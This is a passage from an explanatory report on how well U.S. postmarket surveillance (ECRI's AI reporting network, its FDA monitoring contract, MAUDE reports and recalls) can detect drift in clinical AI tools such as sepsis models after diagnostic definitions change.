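ECRI has extended its problem reporting network to AI and has begun to receive reports. It asks for reports of any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced a risk, a much broader scope than MAUDE's. The network covers AI tools in general, not only AI-enabled devices, so it could receive reports of problems with risk scores that fall outside the device rules. ECRI investigates the reports and tells the people who sent them what it found, but the network still depends on someone noticing a problem.

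### The FDA's contract with ECRI

Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device that is already on sale. According to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), the agency has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. The think tank proposes focusing surveillance on devices whose outputs already give objective cause for concern. That would save money, but it would miss a locked model with an outdated clinical definition, because its outputs stay consistent.

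ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in actual use. Schabacker had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier, saying ECRI was looking for American hospitals to help build a framework for measuring the devices' performance over time where clinicians use them. Health Data Management reported that he gave no timetable or contract value and named no hospitals.

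*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that participating hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group, and that ECRI will recruit them until March 2027. It will analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluations. If the 12 months begin only after recruitment ends, the first full results could not appear before spring 2028.

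Yesil lists drift among the things the system should catch, but does not mention patient outcomes or diagnostic criteria. How useful the project is for changes of definition depends on whether it covers both. A dashboard that showed only how often each device ran and how many patients it flagged would have revealed the Mayo Clinic's idle algorithms and the jump in Mia's recall rate, but it would show nothing unusual when a hospital switched to SOFA-2.

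If the project had outcome data, ECRI could compare hospitals that had adopted new criteria with those that had not, since hospitals will switch at different times. No single hospital can make that comparison. The staggered upgrades in Aberdeen isolated the effect of the software in a similar way. Each hospital would need a dated record of its definitions, or the pooled data would mix old labels with new ones. The hospitals that volunteer may also have larger informatics teams than most, in which case the dashboards would overstate how well other hospitals monitor.

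### Little harm, or nobody in a position to see it?

The shortage of reports could mean that drift does little harm. Most models in live use assist a doctor who has other information, and many of the models that researchers have followed kept ranking patients well for years. People do report AI devices when the error is plain, as the microbe and glucose reports show. Some industry groups think the existing rules are enough. In their comments to the FDA, described in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, they cite existing quality-system duties, such as handling complaints and controlling faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, also wants the FDA to use quality systems for monitoring, although it calls the agency's interest in data drift timely and essential.

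Those controls can work only on problems that somebody has noticed, and the recall data suggest that the public record misses many. In Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE or in the European notices. In Lin and colleagues' study, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no report in MAUDE. Some matches may have failed because of differences in names or numbers. Even so, manufacturers' internal checks evidently found many faults serious enough to correct without any public report from a user, so an absence of reports is weak evidence that a device is sound.

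How much an absence of reports tells us depends on how often people report errors. In the invented example of a widened definition, the model missed 280 more cases among 10,000 patients. If one missed case in 1,000 led to a report, the chance of no reports at all would be 0.999²⁸⁰, or 76%. If one in 100 did, it would be 0.99²⁸⁰, or 6%. Finding no reports would therefore be fairly strong evidence against such a problem at the higher reporting rate, but almost no evidence at the lower one. The reporting rate can't be estimated from MAUDE alone, because MAUDE has no record of the errors that nobody reported.

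| Kind of data | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | That someone linked a particular failure to a device | How common the failure is, and whether accuracy has fallen |
| Recalls | That a manufacturer or the FDA found a fault worth correcting | Faults that nobody looked for |
| Public summaries | Which results and methods a hospital can compare with its own | What a manufacturer monitors privately |
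| Outcomes from hospitals | Whether a model's accuracy has changed | The reason, unless the hospital also records its definitions |

The low number of reports offers some reassurance about sudden and obvious faults, such as flipped images or a system that will not start, because users can see these faults and manufacturers do issue recalls for them. It offers none about changes of definition, because the reporting form has no place to record them and users may not recognise the resulting errors.

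A direct check would be inexpensive. If ten of ECRI's hospitals each relabelled about 180 randomly chosen patients under SOFA-2, together they would have the roughly 1,760 needed to detect a fall in a sepsis model's sensitivity from 80% to 63%, even if only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. The hospitals would all have to use the same model at the same cut-off, and the average result could hide poor performance at one of them. It would still be better evidence than MAUDE can provide, however many more years the FDA collects reports on the current reporting form.
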